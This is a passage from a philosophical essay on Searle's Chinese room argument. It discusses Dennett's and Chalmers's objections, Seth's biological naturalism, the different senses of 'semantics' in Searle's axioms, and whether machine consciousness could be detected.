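This gives Searle what he needs from Axiom 3 without any premise about syntax and semantics. It also makes the whole argument depend on two claims about consciousness that are not among the axioms.

### Dennett's charge and Searle's answer

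Dennett had made a similar point in 1987. He charged that Searle had confused the claim that semantics cannot be derived from syntax with the claim that the *consciousness* of semantics cannot be. His evidence was a passage in which Searle allowed that a robot might function successfully in the world and still be "a total zombie", a being with no conscious experience. Searle did not consider that such a robot might understand things unconsciously. Dennett therefore thought that the derivation was a distraction and that Searle really relied on people's intuitions about consciousness.

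Dennett also denies that anything has intrinsic intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines because this helps us predict their behaviour. In his view, all intentionality is derived, and people get theirs from natural selection, which has no thoughts of its own. He therefore thinks the right program on a fast enough machine can have the only kind of semantics there is, and he rejects both Axiom 2, as Searle understands it, and Axiom 3.

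Searle's example of the falling stone challenges Dennett's view. Dennett can answer that attributing wishes to the stone doesn't help us predict anything that the law of gravity doesn't already predict, whereas supposing that a chess program wants to win is often the only practical way to predict its moves. His view therefore doesn't imply that everything has a mind. It is harder to believe that one's own desire for a cold beer is real only in the sense that attributing it is useful.

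When Searle and Dennett argued again in The New York Review of Books in 1995, Searle replied that Dennett had misstated his position by limiting it to conscious understanding. Searle's claim was that the man in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese at all, because syntax is not sufficient for understanding, "whether conscious or unconscious." He also accused Dennett of assuming that whatever behaves as if it had mental states must have them.

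This answer weakens the evidence from the room. Searle says in the same reply that appearance and reality coincide for conscious states, so anyone who seems to himself to be conscious is conscious. That is a good reason to trust the man about his conscious understanding, but not about any unconscious understanding. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, deny seeing an object and yet can point to it far more accurately than chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hauser accuses Searle of wrongly inferring that he really understands nothing because it seems obvious to him that he understands nothing.

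Searle could reply that unconscious understanding must at least be capable of becoming conscious, and that nothing suggests the man's could. This position is consistent, so Dennett was probably wrong to call it a confusion. But it relies on the connection principle, so Dennett was right that the case depends on consciousness.

### The shift to consciousness

Searle called consciousness the central mental notion in 1992, and in his 2010 version of the argument he added it to the things that a program cannot guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the original argument does not directly support this addition. Someone might hold that a program can produce understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

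Searle first directed the argument against machine intentionality, but Chalmers concluded from Searle's later writings that the real issue was consciousness (*The Conscious Mind*, 1996, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Searle thinks that intentionality requires consciousness and that computers lack it.

If Chalmers is right, Axiom 3 should say that syntax is not sufficient for consciousness. Chalmers accepts this in the strict sense of "sufficient", because he thinks a physical copy of a person without consciousness is logically possible. But on his view, all the facts about neurons don't guarantee consciousness either. A believer in strong AI could give up the claim that programs guarantee consciousness in every possible world and still hold that the right program always produces it under our laws of nature. Chalmers holds a similar view about causal organisation.

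Axiom 4, that brains cause minds, does not decide between them. In a 1997 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Chalmers wrote that this sort of claim states the problem without solving it, because it does not identify which of the brain's properties produce consciousness, or by what laws.

In 2025 and 2026, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defended the view that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He calls this view biological naturalism, the name Searle gave his own position. Seth links conscious experience to the way living things regulate and continually rebuild themselves. He also argues that what a brain does cannot be cleanly separated from what it is made of, as a program can be separated from a computer. Critics reply that even if every known conscious being is alive, life may not be what makes them conscious. Ned Block, who takes the biological view seriously,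 pointed out in 2025 that machines look like better candidates for consciousness if we emphasise the computations a system performs, while simple animals do if we emphasise biological mechanisms.

If Seth is right, he has begun to specify the causal powers that Axiom 4 leaves open. His view would also support Conclusion 4, that brains do not produce minds solely by running a program, at least for conscious minds. This support would not depend on Axiom 3. His view bears on Axiom 2 only if mental contents must be potentially conscious. If they need not be, a lifeless machine could have states that are about things without having any experience.

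### Keeping to one sense

The argument is valid as long as "semantics" has the same sense throughout, but the choice of sense affects how well supported the premises are and what the argument proves. Axiom 1, that programs are formal, does not depend on this choice if "formal" means only that a program's rules do not mention meaning.

| Sense of "semantics" | Axiom 2 (minds have it) | Axiom 3 (syntax does not suffice for it) | Conclusion 1 |
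|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Widely accepted, though Dennett denies that the content is intrinsic | Externalists accept it, and theorists who define content by internal role reject it | No program by itself guarantees that a system's states are about anything |
| Understanding | True of people, less clearly of every mind | Depends on whether anything in the room understands Chinese | No program guarantees that anything understands |
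| Awareness | True of people, and of every mind only if minds must be conscious | Plausible on the strict reading, but brain processes may not suffice either | No program guarantees a conscious mind |

For content, a successful theory of meaning would settle the matter, by showing whether relations inside a system are enough.

The parties would have to agree on whether understanding consists of abilities. If it does, we can test for it, and current language models already pass many of the tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if a system could use language as well as people do in every context and still not "really" understand, real understanding would be undetectable and irrelevant to the purposes of language. Someone who thinks understanding requires more than abilities has to say what else it requires. The most likely candidates are content and awareness, so the dispute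 would probably shift to those.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle proposes a method for detecting consciousness that relies on the principle that the same causes have the same effects. Neuroscientists would identify exactly what causes consciousness in people and then look for the same causes in other species. He thinks we have already learned in this way how a cat's colour vision resembles ours. But he admits that the method gives only sufficient conditions for consciousness. To show that a machine is not conscious, scientists would need to know which causes are necessary. Searle is confident that the computer he uses every day is unconscious, but he says that no one can prove it.

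In the same book, Searle imagines a case that shows why this would be difficult. Surgeons gradually replace a patient's failing brain with silicon chips, and the patient's consciousness fades while the body keeps talking normally. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, objects that the chips might instead have produced a new consciousness, which has taken over the body and sincerely believes it is the patient. Neither the doctors nor the fading patient could tell which had happened.
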